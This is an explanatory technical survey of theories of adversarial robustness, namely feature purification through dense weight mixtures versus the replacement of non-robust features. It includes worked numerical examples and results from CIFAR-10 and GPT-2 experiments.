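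The size of the attack follows from the weights. The mixture in each neuron has a length of about (k/d)·√d = k/√d. A perturbation of length ε along Mw* therefore changes each neuron's inner product by about εk/√d. About k neurons are active on any input, and since all their mixtures point the same way, the changes add up to

ε·k²/√d

This reaches the typical output of 1 when ε is about √d/k².

The argument works only if k is larger than about d^(1/3) and well below √d. The lower limit is needed because an attack of length √d/k² is shorter than 1/√k only when k is above it. If k is smaller, the mixtures are still there, but exploiting them takes a perturbation so large that it could also fool a pure network. The upper limit keeps the mixture small next to M_j. The theorem uses k = d^0.36, just above the lower limit.

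### A worked example

Let d be 1,000,000 and k be 144, about d^0.36, and let every unknown constant be 1. Let every entry of w* also be 1, so the label is the sign of the sum of the hidden coordinates. Each active coordinate is either 1/12 or −1/12, so none is at full strength, and there is no noise. Each dictionary direction has one neuron with a threshold of 1/24. These numbers are illustrative because the theorem does not give the constants.

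Each neuron has weight 1 on its own direction and 0.000144 on each of the 999,999 others. The mixture of those other directions has length 0.000144 × √999,999 ≈ 0.144, which is about 14% of the weight vector's total length, so the cosine between the weight vector and the neuron's own direction is 0.99.

On a clean input, an active neuron's own direction contributes about 0.083 in size to its inner product, and the mixture contributes about 0.00014. Together, the mixtures of all 144 active neurons add about 0.02 to the size of the output. The network's typical output is about 0.5 in size, because the sum of the hidden coordinates has a typical size of 1 and the thresholds reduce the output to about half of that. The mixtures' contribution always has the right sign, so it makes the network slightly more confident in the correct answer, which lowers the clean loss.

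An attacker now subtracts a vector of length 1/12 along Mw* from an input of class +1. This lowers every hidden coordinate by about 0.00008 and has two effects:

- **Through the pure parts:** each active neuron's inner product falls by 0.00008, and 144 × 0.00008 ≈ 0.01.
- **Through the mixtures:** each active neuron's inner product falls by 0.144 × 1/12 = 0.012, and 144 × 0.012 ≈ 1.7.

The total is well above the typical output, whether we use the full value of 1 or the 0.5 that remains after the thresholds. It changes the answer on all but about one input in a thousand. The thresholds don't prevent this because the mixtures act through neurons that are already active. The change of 0.012 is well below 1/24 (about 0.042), so it doesn't activate any inactive neurons.

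The mixtures contribute 0.02 on clean inputs and 1.7 under attack because the attack has a much larger component along Mw*. That component is about 0.001 for a typical clean input and 0.083 for the attack, about 83 times as large.

A perturbation of length 1/12 is at the limit of what a pure network could withstand, because an attacker who spread that length over just the 144 active coordinates could change the network's output by 1. The table compares the shortest perturbation that shifts each classifier's output by about 1, ignoring constants and the effect of the thresholds on the output's size.

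| Classifier | Length needed | With d = 1,000,000 and k = 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with weights Mw* | 1/√d | 0.001 |
| Network after clean training | √d/k² | 0.048 |
| Network of pure neurons | 1/√k | 0.083 |

The clean-trained network is thus far more robust than the linear classifier, and a pure network would be only about 1.7 times as robust as the clean-trained one. With k = d^0.36 this ratio is d^0.04, which grows without limit but would reach ten only at a dimension of 10²⁵. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so for networks of realistic size the formula for the weights is a better guide than the predicted fall in robust accuracy from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

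### Why common remedies do not remove the mixture

More data does not remove the mixture, because the average training update contains Mw*. Additional examples only reduce the random error around that average, so the mixture is not a result of overfitting.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, does not remove the mixture either. In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, each step adds about k/d² to the weight on each of the other directions, and decay removes about 1/d of that weight, so the two balance when the weight is about k/d. The weight on the neuron's own direction gains about 1/d per step and loses the same fraction to decay, so it settles at about 1. Stronger decay would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave their ratio at k/d. To remove the mixture selectively, a penalty would have to be larger for many tiny weights than for one large weight.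 Ordinary weight decay does the opposite because it barely penalises tiny weights.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis, the mixture persists throughout a very long period of further training. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks once the network classifies an example confidently, but this slows the growth of the pure part as well as the mixture, and nothing in the clean loss pushes the mixture back down. Weight decay also keeps the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears, so the gradient has a provable lower bound.

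All three remedies fail because they measure only performance on clean data, where the mixture is very slightly useful. Adversarial training instead computes the loss on adversarial inputs, where the mixture is harmful.

### Why one attack works on many networks

The direction Mw* depends only on the dictionary and the labelling rule. Two networks with different starting weights will assign dictionary directions to different neurons, but their neurons acquire nearly the same mixture, so a perturbation computed for one network also fools the other.

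The attacker also needs almost no information about the individual input. They subtract a multiple of Mw* from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1, regardless of which coordinates are active. By contrast, an effective attack on a pure network has to target the directions present in each input.

An attacker could estimate Mw* without a network by averaging y·x over many labelled examples. In the worked example, this average has a length of only about 0.0008, while a single input has a length of 1, so the attacker would need about 1.6 million examples for the true direction to be as strong as the random error in the average. Clean training does much the same averaging, which is why the direction ends up in the weights.

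Adversarial examples for real image networks often transfer from one network to another, as this model predicts. But other theories explain the transfer by fragile patterns in the data or by shared ways of packing features together.

### Evidence from image networks

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether clean training damages robustness even when it starts from good features. They froze layers from an adversarially trained network and trained the layers above them on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network had 0% robust accuracy. This fits the claim that clean training creates new flaws in the weights it can change.

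New hidden neurons may explain why this result differs from that of Loo and colleagues, whose linear model stayed robust after clean training on frozen adversarially trained features. Their model had no new hidden neurons. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the mixtures form in hidden weights, so a linear model on frozen features would have no new place for them. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including how the networks use the frozen features, so this is only a possible explanation.

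In the images that Microsoft Research presents, perturbations computed against clean-trained networks look like random noise spread over the whole picture. An attack that works through dense mixtures should look like this, but so should an attack on many other kinds of fragile network.

More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial examples. It measures the input gradient, which records how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Adversarial training made the gradient sparser and reduced its ℓ1 norm. At a small radius, it did this while keeping accuracy at about the level of clean training, so the dense part of the gradient seems to contribute little to clean accuracy.

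This evidence is indirect. The study counts pixels, but a dense mixture combines many elements of the dictionary, and nobody knows the dictionary for photographs. An ℓ1 penalty can also make gradients sparse when the hidden neurons contain no dense mixtures, just as it made the weights sparse in the two-coordinate regression under ℓ∞ attack.

The theory also relies heavily on sparsity. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024), which uses the same kind of data model, calls sparse coding a key assumption. An attacker can exploit neurons that mix features because they give weight to features absent from the input, which a pure neuron would ignore. If every feature were active in every input, an attacker could use all of them at once, and separating them into different neurons would not help.

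Allen-Zhu and Li write in one version of their abstract that adversarial examples "are due to" dense mixtures, and in another that the mixtures are "one of the causes". Their theorems support the weaker wording, since they establish the mechanism for two-layer networks and one family of data. According to Microsoft Research, they regard the finding as very provisional. Photographs have much more structure than sparsity alone, and the flaws that clean training leaves in real networks may have a structure that "dense" does not capture.

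## The view that adversarial training removes only that small flaw

If clean training gives each neuron the right direction plus a dense mixture, removing only the mixture could make the network robust. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that adversarial training does roughly this, and they call the process feature purification. They claim that it mostly purifies a small part of each feature that clean training has already found, rather than learning new robust features or removing existing non-robust ones.

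### A test based on angles

Allen-Zhu and Li also state the principle in measurable form. For each neuron, they compare three weight vectors: the random starting weights, the weights after clean training, and the weights after further adversarial training of the clean-trained network. They measure similarity by the absolute value of the cosine between two vectors. For most neurons, this value should be at most about 0.2 between the starting weights and either trained vector, and at least about 0.8 between the two trained vectors.

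A cosine of 0.8 is strong evidence that two vectors with many entries are related. A typical neuron in an image network might have 576 weights, and two random vectors with that many entries usually have a cosine of about 0.04. But a network could pass the 0.8 threshold after changing much more than the theory predicts. In the worked example with a million dictionary directions, removing the entire mixture leaves a cosine of 0.99. At a cosine of 0.8, 36% of the new vector's squared length lies at right angles to the old one.

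### How adversarial examples expose the mixture

In the sparse-coding model, each input x of class y that activates a neuron changes that neuron's weights by a multiple of y·x. Adversarial training replaces x with x + δ, which adds a multiple of y·δ to this change. The attacker chooses δ to push the output away from the correct class, so y·δ points against the network's gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest.

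In the worked example, 144 neurons are active on a typical input, and the gradient is the sum of their weight vectors. The neurons' own directions are perpendicular to one another, so their sum has length √144 = 12. The mixtures all point along Mw*, so their lengths add up to 144 × 0.144 ≈ 20.7. An attacker who takes one step along the gradient therefore moves the input mostly along Mw*.

The table shows the average effect on one neuron when the attack has an ℓ2 radius of 0.02. The numbers exclude the learning rate, and every example has equal weight.

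| Part of the neuron's weights | Push from the clean input | Push from the perturbation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own direction | +0.0055 | −0.0008 | +0.0047 |
| The direction Mw* | +0.0008 | −0.0173 | −0.0165 |

The perturbations shrink the mixture about 20 times as fast as clean inputs build it up. The neuron's own direction still grows, because the perturbations cancel only a small part of the clean signal.

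The process also slows as the mixtures shrink, because the gradient turns towards the features present in the input and the attack contains less of Mw*. By the same calculation, the two pushes balance when the mixtures are about 2% of their original size.

This works only if the attack radius is small enough. Once the mixtures are gone, an attack with a radius above about 0.066 would, on average, push down the neuron's own direction more than the clean input pushes it up, and adversarial training would start to erase the feature itself.

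Removing the mixtures in this example raises robust accuracy from about 35% to about 63% at radius 0.02, and from about 2% to about 23% at radius 0.05. These are large gains from a change to about 2% of the squared weights, but even a million dimensions are too few for the near-perfect robustness that the theory predicts in the limit.

### What Allen-Zhu and Li prove about adversarial training

Their theorem covers a two-layer network that has first gone through clean training and then continues with adversarial examples. The radius is somewhat smaller than the limit of about 1/√k that a network of pure neurons could withstand. As the dimension d grows, the following three results hold with high probability:

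- **Robustness to the training attack:** the network correctly classifies almost all inputs perturbed by the attack used in training.
- **Robustness to every attack:** if training uses the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a single ℓ2 step along the gradient, almost all inputs are safe from every perturbation within the radius.
- **A small change in the weights:** the squared changes to all the weight vectors, added together, are a vanishing share of the total squared weight after clean training.

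Training against the simple FGM attack protects against all other small perturbations because a small perturbation switches very few neurons on or off, so the network is almost linear near most inputs. FGM finds the most damaging perturbation of a linear function, so an input that withstands FGM with some room to spare also withstands any other perturbation of the same length. This argument fails at larger radii, where perturbations switch many neurons. Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training gives no protection against PGD at these radii.

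The bound on the weight change is consistent with the size of the mixtures. Each mixture has length about k/√d, so its share of the squared weight is about k²/d. With k = d^0.36, this share is d^−0.28, which is about 2% at a million dimensions and goes to zero as d grows. The bound applies to the network as a whole, so it still allows a small fraction of the neurons to change completely.

The theorem also does not determine the exact final features. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that training with a weak attack need not remove the whole mixture. In the extreme case, the "attack" never changes the input, so adversarial training is just more clean training, and the network is robust to that attack although its mixtures are intact. Random noise is almost as weak. In the worked example, a random perturbation of length 0.02 has a component of only about 0.00002 along Mw*, and that component is as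 likely to be positive as negative.

Even under FGM, a network could become robust without being fully purified. At the radii in the theorem, the mixtures are too strong for robustness by a factor of at most about d^0.04 (1.7 in a million dimensions), so shrinking them by slightly more than that is enough. The weight changes show that FGM training reduces the mixtures well beyond this point, but robust accuracy alone could not distinguish a purified network from one that has lost half of each mixture.

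Allen-Zhu and Li prove a similar theorem for ℓ∞ attacks, where purification can help much more. In the simplest case, each dictionary direction is a single input coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change all d of them at once, which makes the mixtures far easier to exploit. A clean-trained network fails at a radius of about 1/k², while a pure network withstands radii up to about 1/k. With k = 144, purification makes the network about 144 times as robust, compared with 1.7 times under ℓ2. For other dictionaries, the gain depends on how the directions are spread over the input coordinates, because rotating the dictionary changes what an ℓ∞ attacker can reach.

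### The CIFAR-10 experiments of 2020

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the principle on ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. They retrained it layer by layer and compared each neuron's weights at the three points described above. Consistent with the principle, the trained weights had little in common with the random starting weights, but the clean-trained and adversarially trained weights were strongly correlated.

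However, they stopped the retraining early, because neurons could otherwise change too much or swap places. Swapping is a problem for the measurement because it changes the weight vectors but not the function. Researchers could deal with this by matching each neuron to its closest counterpart before comparing them. But the experiment should be able to detect a large change in the neurons themselves. Any network stays close to its starting point if training is short enough, so early stopping makes a high cosine more likely whether or not the theory is right.

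Training one layer at a time may also have limited the change, because each layer had to keep working with neighbouring layers that did not change with it. The experiment therefore shows that a modest change to clean-trained features can bring some robustness, but not that full adversarial training would change them no further. A stronger test would continue training until robust accuracy levelled off and compare the result with a network given the same amount of extra clean training.

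In their other experiments, which concern sparsity, Allen-Zhu and Li tried to rebuild both photographs and adversarial perturbations as combinations of a small number of AlexNet features. According to the theory, this should work well for photographs but badly for perturbations computed against a clean-trained network, since those perturbations contain a little of almost every feature. They present the reconstructions as support for this prediction. Because the comparison examines the perturbations, it provides only indirect evidence about the network's weights.

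### Purification as the best solution

Allen-Zhu and Li follow one training algorithm from start to finish. In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues instead ask which networks have the lowest adversarial loss, however they are trained. Their analysis uses the same kind of sparse data and a two-layer network with a fixed readout. Each hidden neuron, or node, outputs the inner product of its weights and the input if that value is above a threshold, and zero otherwise.

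Each neuron in their analysis may respond to up to m features. They prove that many such networks, including ones whose neurons mix features, have almost the lowest possible clean loss. But if a network's adversarial loss is close enough to the minimum, and the number of neurons is in a suitable range, almost all its neurons respond to exactly one feature.

A neuron that responds to m features becomes active when any one of them is present, which lets an attacker use the other m − 1 as well. If the same features always share their neurons, an attacker can use about mk features when k are present, instead of only those k, so a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length does about √m times as much damage.

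This result makes it less likely that purification is specific to one training method. But to simplify the proof, Xing and colleagues assume that all the features in a mixed neuron have weights of similar size, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed neurons have one dominant feature and a faint mixture of others. If a neuron goes from ten equal features to one, the cosine between its old and new weights is 0.32, far below the 0.8 in the purification principle. The theorem therefore supports the claim that robust neurons are pure, but not the claim that purifying them takes only a small change.

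### Purification without labels

Xing and colleagues extended the analysis to contrastive learning, which trains a network without class labels. The network learns from pairs of inputs to give matching outputs for two views of the same object and different outputs for unrelated objects. In their analysis, the attacker perturbs one input of each pair.

In this model, the network compares two inputs by multiplying each feature's strength in one by its strength in the other. Two views of the same object have the same active features. If the attacker adds an absent feature to the first view, the second view still lacks it, so that feature's product is still zero. An unrelated object may well contain the added feature, and then the attack changes the comparison. Impure neurons give the attacker access to more absent features, so they increase the damage mainly for dissimilar pairs.

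A simulation with 1,000 features, about ten of them active in each input, and 10,000 hidden neurons showed this effect. Xing and colleagues set the number of features per neuron by hand and measured the average loss:

| Features per neuron | Dissimilar pairs, clean | Dissimilar pairs, attacked | Similar pairs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.829 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 0.879 | 0.0008 |
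| 5 | 0.741 | 0.912 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.742 | 0.987 | 0.0008 |

Purifying the neurons hardly changes the clean loss, so clean contrastive training does almost nothing to encourage it. Under attack, dissimilar pairs strongly favour pure neurons, while similar pairs make no difference. The accompanying theorem predicts the same pattern. As in the supervised case, this shows which networks the adversarial loss favours, but the simulation did not test whether training finds them.

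### Robust features in a new task

If adversarial training purifies the hidden neurons, a new last layer trained only on clean data should also be robust. Xing and colleagues proved this for their two-layer model and tested it on ResNet-18. They trained the network first on clean and then on adversarial examples, replaced the last layer, and trained the new one on CIFAR-10. They measured robust accuracy with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

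| Training of the network | Training of the new last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Clean only | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |

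The adversarially trained network with its original last layer had a robust accuracy of 49.5%, so it kept most of its robustness after the replacement. It lost that robustness when Allen-Zhu and Li trained several new layers, perhaps because dense mixtures formed in the new hidden neurons. The table is also evidence against the view that adversarial training only reweights the last-layer features. An adversarially trained readout on clean-trained features reached a robust accuracy of only 10.9%, and clean accuracy fell by half.

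Robustness carried over less well between datasets. The network learned its features from CIFAR-100, and a new readout was then trained on those features using clean CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 10.8% with features from supervised adversarial training, 18.5% with features from contrastive adversarial training, and 0% with features from clean training.

These experiments show that the robustness is in the features, but a network that had replaced all its fragile features would give the same results. For real images, Xing and colleagues' only direct evidence of purification is a set of pictures of first-layer filters. After adversarial training, many filters contain fewer colours, and some patterns become simpler. One filter went from four parallel lines to two. It could have lost a small impurity, but it could equally have lost half of what it used to detect. Xing and colleagues do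 not report the cosines that would help to decide which.

### Tests since 2025

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use dense mixtures to explain why adversarial training can miss useful features. They consider images in which either of two features reveals the class, and most images show both. When a network that has already learned one feature begins to learn the other, the new weights come with their own dense mixture, which adversarial training has not yet purified. On images that show both features, this mixture can do more harm under attack than the new feature does good. Training then does not push the network to learn the new feature, even though some images show only that one.

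The argument is only a heuristic, because Zhou and Pei assume how strongly the network responds to each feature instead of deriving it from training. They also misread k as the number of classes. In their numerical example, the combined weight of the mixture is three times that of the feature itself. Still, the argument suggests a limit on the purification principle, which is that adversarial training can only purify a feature that the network has already begun to learn.

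The sparse reconstructions from 2020 were of a network's inputs. More recent experiments reconstruct its activations with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions and combine a few of them at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, one clean-trained and three adversarially trained at ℓ2 radii of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions in use, the activations of the more robust networks were consistently easier to reconstruct. Purification could produce this result by removing the dense mixture, which spreads a little of every feature across the activations. But Gorton and Lewis predicted the result from a different theory, in which robust networks pack fewer features into the same dimensions, so it does not favour either explanation.

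The experiment closest in design to the purification principle used a language model. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, an early model with 124 million parameters, on the same billion tokens of text. One copy was trained only on clean text. For the other, half the weight in the loss came from examples in which a ten-step attack had perturbed the vectors that represent the words. The attack raised the loss by 1.64 in the clean-trained copy and by 0.36 in the adversarially trained one.

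Elimadi then tested both copies on sentences that mention two people, where the model has to predict which name comes next. Both were more than 99% accurate.

| Measurement | Clean-trained copy | Adversarially trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of the sparse autoencoder | 1.160 | 1.129 |
| Autoencoder features active on the task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Connections needed to recover 70% of the behaviour | 512 | 1,000 |
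| Connections needed to recover 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Connections needed to recover 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The last three rows come from keeping the most important of the model's 32,491 internal connections and replacing the signals in the others with signals from a sentence in which the names are swapped. The clean-trained copy needs no more connections than the adversarially trained copy to reproduce most of the behaviour, but far more to reproduce the last part. This may be because its behaviour depends partly on a very large number of tiny contributions, which adversarial training removes. That would resemble purification, but Elimadi did not test this explanation.

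The experiment cannot show whether the features stayed the same. Elimadi measured activations and connections but did not compare the neurons' weights before and after training. Each copy also had an autoencoder with its own dictionary, so the 26% fall in active features might mean that the features became cleaner or that some disappeared.

Other recent work suggests that adversarial training sometimes removes features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) compares clean and adversarial training in toy models whose true features are known, and finds that adversarial training drops more of these features than clean training at every level of sparsity tested. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training can raise or lower the number of features, depending on the complexity of the task and the capacity of the network. Both results conflict with the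 claim that adversarial training neither adds nor removes features, if that claim applies to adversarial training in general. They are easier to reconcile with the narrower claim that Allen-Zhu and Li prove, about a network whose features are already nearly pure when adversarial training begins.

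## The view that whole non-robust features give way to robust ones

Feature purification assumes that clean training already finds nearly the right features. In an older view, clean training learns many features that predict the label well but are fragile, and adversarial training makes the network rely on more robust features instead. On this view, the fragile features are real patterns in the data, and a network trained only for accuracy uses them because they improve its accuracy.

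### One reliable coordinate and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple data model of this situation. The first coordinate of an input equals the label y (+1 or −1) with probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

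When d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The average is therefore a better predictor than the reliable coordinate.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label. This changes their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the accuracy of the average to 0.13%. The same attack moves the first coordinate only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign does not change.

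The classifier with the highest accuracy on clean inputs, 99.95%, uses all the coordinates and weights each by how much evidence it provides. On a typical input, the weak coordinates together provide about six times as much evidence as the first coordinate. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy falls below 1%.

Every other classifier faces the same conflict. Tsipras and his co-authors proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) at any ℓ∞ radius of 2η or more. With p = 95%, clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

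This is because 5% of inputs have a misleading first coordinate. A classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most a fifth of these wrong, and on the others its answer must agree with the weak coordinates. The attack reverses the weak coordinates of the remaining 95% of inputs, so that they look exactly like inputs of the opposite class whose first coordinate is misleading. The classifier therefore assigns at least four fifths of them to the opposite class and gets at most a fifth right, or 19% of all inputs.

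Tsipras and colleagues also analysed training in this model, using a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, for η at least 4/√d and p at most 97.5%. Minimising the clean loss gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Minimising the adversarial loss instead makes both accuracies equal p, even at radii close to 1.

In a linear classifier, removing a feature means setting its weight to zero, so replacing features is an extreme form of reweighting them. The two theories differ only for networks that learn their features, where adversarial training might determine which features the network learns to detect.

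### Defining robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned this contrast into general definitions. They scale every feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, and then compute two numbers:

usefulness of f = the average of y·f(x)

usefulness under attack = the average of [ the minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ]

A feature is useful if the first number is positive, and robust if the second is positive too. It is a useful non-robust feature if the first is clearly positive and the second is negative, which means that an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong class. In the example above, the numbers are:

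| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack (ℓ∞ radius 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable coordinate | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak coordinate | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak coordinates | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Whether a feature is robust depends on the attack. At a radius of 0.02, the average of the weak coordinates would keep a usefulness of 0.32 and count as robust. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) adapts the definitions to several classes by calling a feature non-robust if a small perturbation makes it indicate another class.

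These definitions do not distinguish replacement from purification. Ilyas et al. acknowledge that a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can combine into a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Neuron 1 in the earlier two-neuron network is such a feature, so removing its small tail would count as replacement. An experiment by Ilyas et al. with deliberately mislabelled images suggests that some non-robust features are not such combinations.

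Non-robust features can also give way gradually. Ilyas et al. analysed a model in which each class is a Gaussian cluster and the classifier estimates the clusters' mean and covariance. Under ℓ2 attack, it still learns the right mean but overestimates the variance. For independent directions, a true variance of s becomes

s/2 + c + √(cs + s²/4)

where c grows with the perturbation radius. The classifier's weight on a direction is the mean divided by the variance. When c is 0.1, the weight falls by 16% for a direction with variance 1, but by 93% for one with variance 0.01. Clean training puts a large weight on a low-variance direction because it separates the classes precisely, and this is also what lets a small perturbation do great damage.

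### A dataset built from a robust network

If non-robust features in the data make networks fragile, clean training on images without those features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and his co-authors used an adversarially trained network to decide which features to keep.

Ilyas et al. (2019) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and altered its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same last-layer features as x. They then gave the altered image the label of x. The features that the robust network uses should still predict the label in the new dataset. Any other features come mostly from the random starting image, so they should be unrelated to the label.

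As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from a clean-trained network. They also made a version of each dataset starting from random noise instead of images. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on these datasets, measured on the original test images.

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
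| Clean, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Clean, robust dataset (from images) | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Clean, robust dataset (from noise) | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Clean, control dataset (from images) | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Clean, control dataset (from noise) | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Clean training on the robust dataset produced substantial robustness, while clean training on the control datasets produced almost none. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the images were not simply encoding the original network's weights.

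However, the new networks were much less robust than the adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports a wider gap at a radius of 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 2.0% for clean training on the robust dataset and 61.6% for adversarial training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained encoders on robust features without labels and found that the encoders were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. They also found that non-robust features are much less useful in contrastive learning and other kinds of training without labels, and concluded that these features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to generally useful patterns.

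The gap may exist because the robust dataset is imperfect. The procedure matches the robust network's features only approximately, and other features may still be related to the label. Dense mixtures could also explain the gap, because clean training might create them even on a dataset that contained only robust features.

### Images made of patches

Li and Li extended the replacement theory to a network that learns its own features. In their data model, an image consists of P patches, each a list of d numbers. Each of the k classes has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v. Every feature is a single coordinate of a patch, and no two features share a coordinate.

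To generate an image, the model picks a class y at random and divides the patches into robust and non-robust ones. Their contents are:

- robust patch: α·u_y + noise
- non-robust patch: β·v_y + noise

Here α and β are the strengths of the robust and non-robust features. Li and Li assume that α is much larger than β. They also assume that non-robust features are so much more common that the sum of β³ over the non-robust patches is much larger than the sum of α³ over the robust ones.

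The robust patches are like a cat's ears or an elephant's trunk, which are easy to see but occupy only a small part of a photograph. The non-robust patches are like faint textures elsewhere in the image. Their signal is about as strong as the noise, so they look like noise to a person. The perturbation radius is about the same size, so an attacker can erase a non-robust feature but not a robust one.

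Theorists have used patch data of this kind to study several aspects of deep learning. For example, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a similar approach to explain why a student network can fail to become robust when it learns from a highly robust teacher.

The network has two layers and is convolutional, which means that it applies the same weight vectors, called filters, to every patch. Each class i has its own m filters, and the network's output for the class is the sum of their responses:

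F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p σ(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩)

The function σ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for negative z, proportional to z³ for small positive z, and linear beyond a threshold. The network predicts the class with the largest output.

Filters aligned with either the robust or the non-robust features would classify clean images almost perfectly. High clean accuracy therefore does not require non-robust features, unlike in the model of Tsipras et al. The training process determines which features the network learns.

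### Why clean training learns the non-robust features

During training, each filter for class i is approximately

w ≈ A·u_i + B·v_i

plus small components along other directions. Early in training, while the responses are still small, one step of clean training changes the two main components as follows:

A ← A + c·A²·(sum of α³ over the robust patches)

B ← B + c·B²·(sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

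The constant c includes the learning rate. The cubes come from the smoothed ReLU, which makes a filter's response to a robust patch proportional to (αA)³. The slope of that response with respect to A is therefore proportional to α³A².

Li and Li's simulation used 16 patches, one robust with strength 2 and fifteen non-robust with strength 1. The cubed strengths sum to 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one, so the non-robust feature grows faster even though it is half as strong per patch.

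Because the equations contain A² and B², a component grows faster the larger it already is, which turns this moderate advantage into a very large one. If A and B start at the same small value and the equations continue to hold, A has only slightly more than doubled by the time B becomes very large. The network then classifies its training images correctly and the gradient of the loss shrinks, so A is unlikely to catch up.

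Li and Li prove that, for large d, clean training from random weights very probably has this outcome. The trained network has close to 100% clean accuracy and also classifies images correctly when the robust features are missing, but its robust accuracy is close to zero. The attack in the proof replaces the true class's non-robust feature in each non-robust patch with another class's. It doesn't use the network's weights, so the same perturbation would fool any network that had learned these features.

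### How robust features overtake under attack

In the adversarial training that Li and Li analyse, the attacker takes one step along the gradient to lower the output for the correct class. The perturbation is proportional to the gradient, up to a limit of ε in each coordinate. The growth equations become approximately

A ← A + c·A²·(sum of α³·(1 − min{ε/α, a})³)

B ← B + c·B²·(sum of β³·(1 − min{ε/β, b})³)

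where a and b are the fractions of each feature that the attack would remove if there were no limit on its size. They grow with the attack's step size and with the cubes of the components A and B that the network has already learned.

At first the filters are small, so the gradient and the perturbation are small too. Training therefore proceeds much like clean training, and B grows faster than A. As B grows, the attack on the non-robust patches gets stronger. Because the radius ε is at least as large as β, b can rise to 1. When it does, the attack cancels the non-robust feature completely and B stops growing.

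The attack can't do this to the robust feature, because it can remove at most ε from a strength of α. So A keeps growing and eventually overtakes B.

In the simulation, the radius is 1.2 and the attack's step size is 1,000. A single filter with B = 0.1 is enough to produce a perturbation of about 1,000 × 0.1³ = 1, which cancels a non-robust patch of strength 1. The robust patch keeps a strength of at least 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The cube of its strength therefore falls from 8 to no less than 0.512, about 6% of the original, while the cube for the non-robust patches falls to zero.

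The simulation had two classes, 100 training images and 100 filters per class. Under clean training, the non-robust features dominated throughout. Under adversarial training, the network first learned mainly non-robust features and reached perfect clean accuracy with zero robust accuracy. Around epoch 150, the non-robust features began to grow more slowly, and the robust features and robust accuracy began to rise.

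Li and Li's theorem on adversarial training also starts from random weights. They conclude that, after enough training, the network very probably

- classifies its training images correctly under every perturbation within the radius,
- classifies new images correctly when they contain only robust features, and
- has a robust accuracy close to 100% on new images.

The theorem shows that the network learns robust features, but not that it erases the non-robust ones. In the growth equations above, B stops growing but does not shrink. The full equations also contain a term that pushes B down, because the attack subtracts some of the non-robust feature from the robust patches. Even so, the proof shows only that B stays small compared with A.

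In the simulation's first phase, a filter with a B of just 0.1 can still produce a correct answer. It contributes only about 0.005 to the correct output, but this is enough if the other outputs are even smaller. A network could therefore continue to recognise non-robust features when no robust feature is present.

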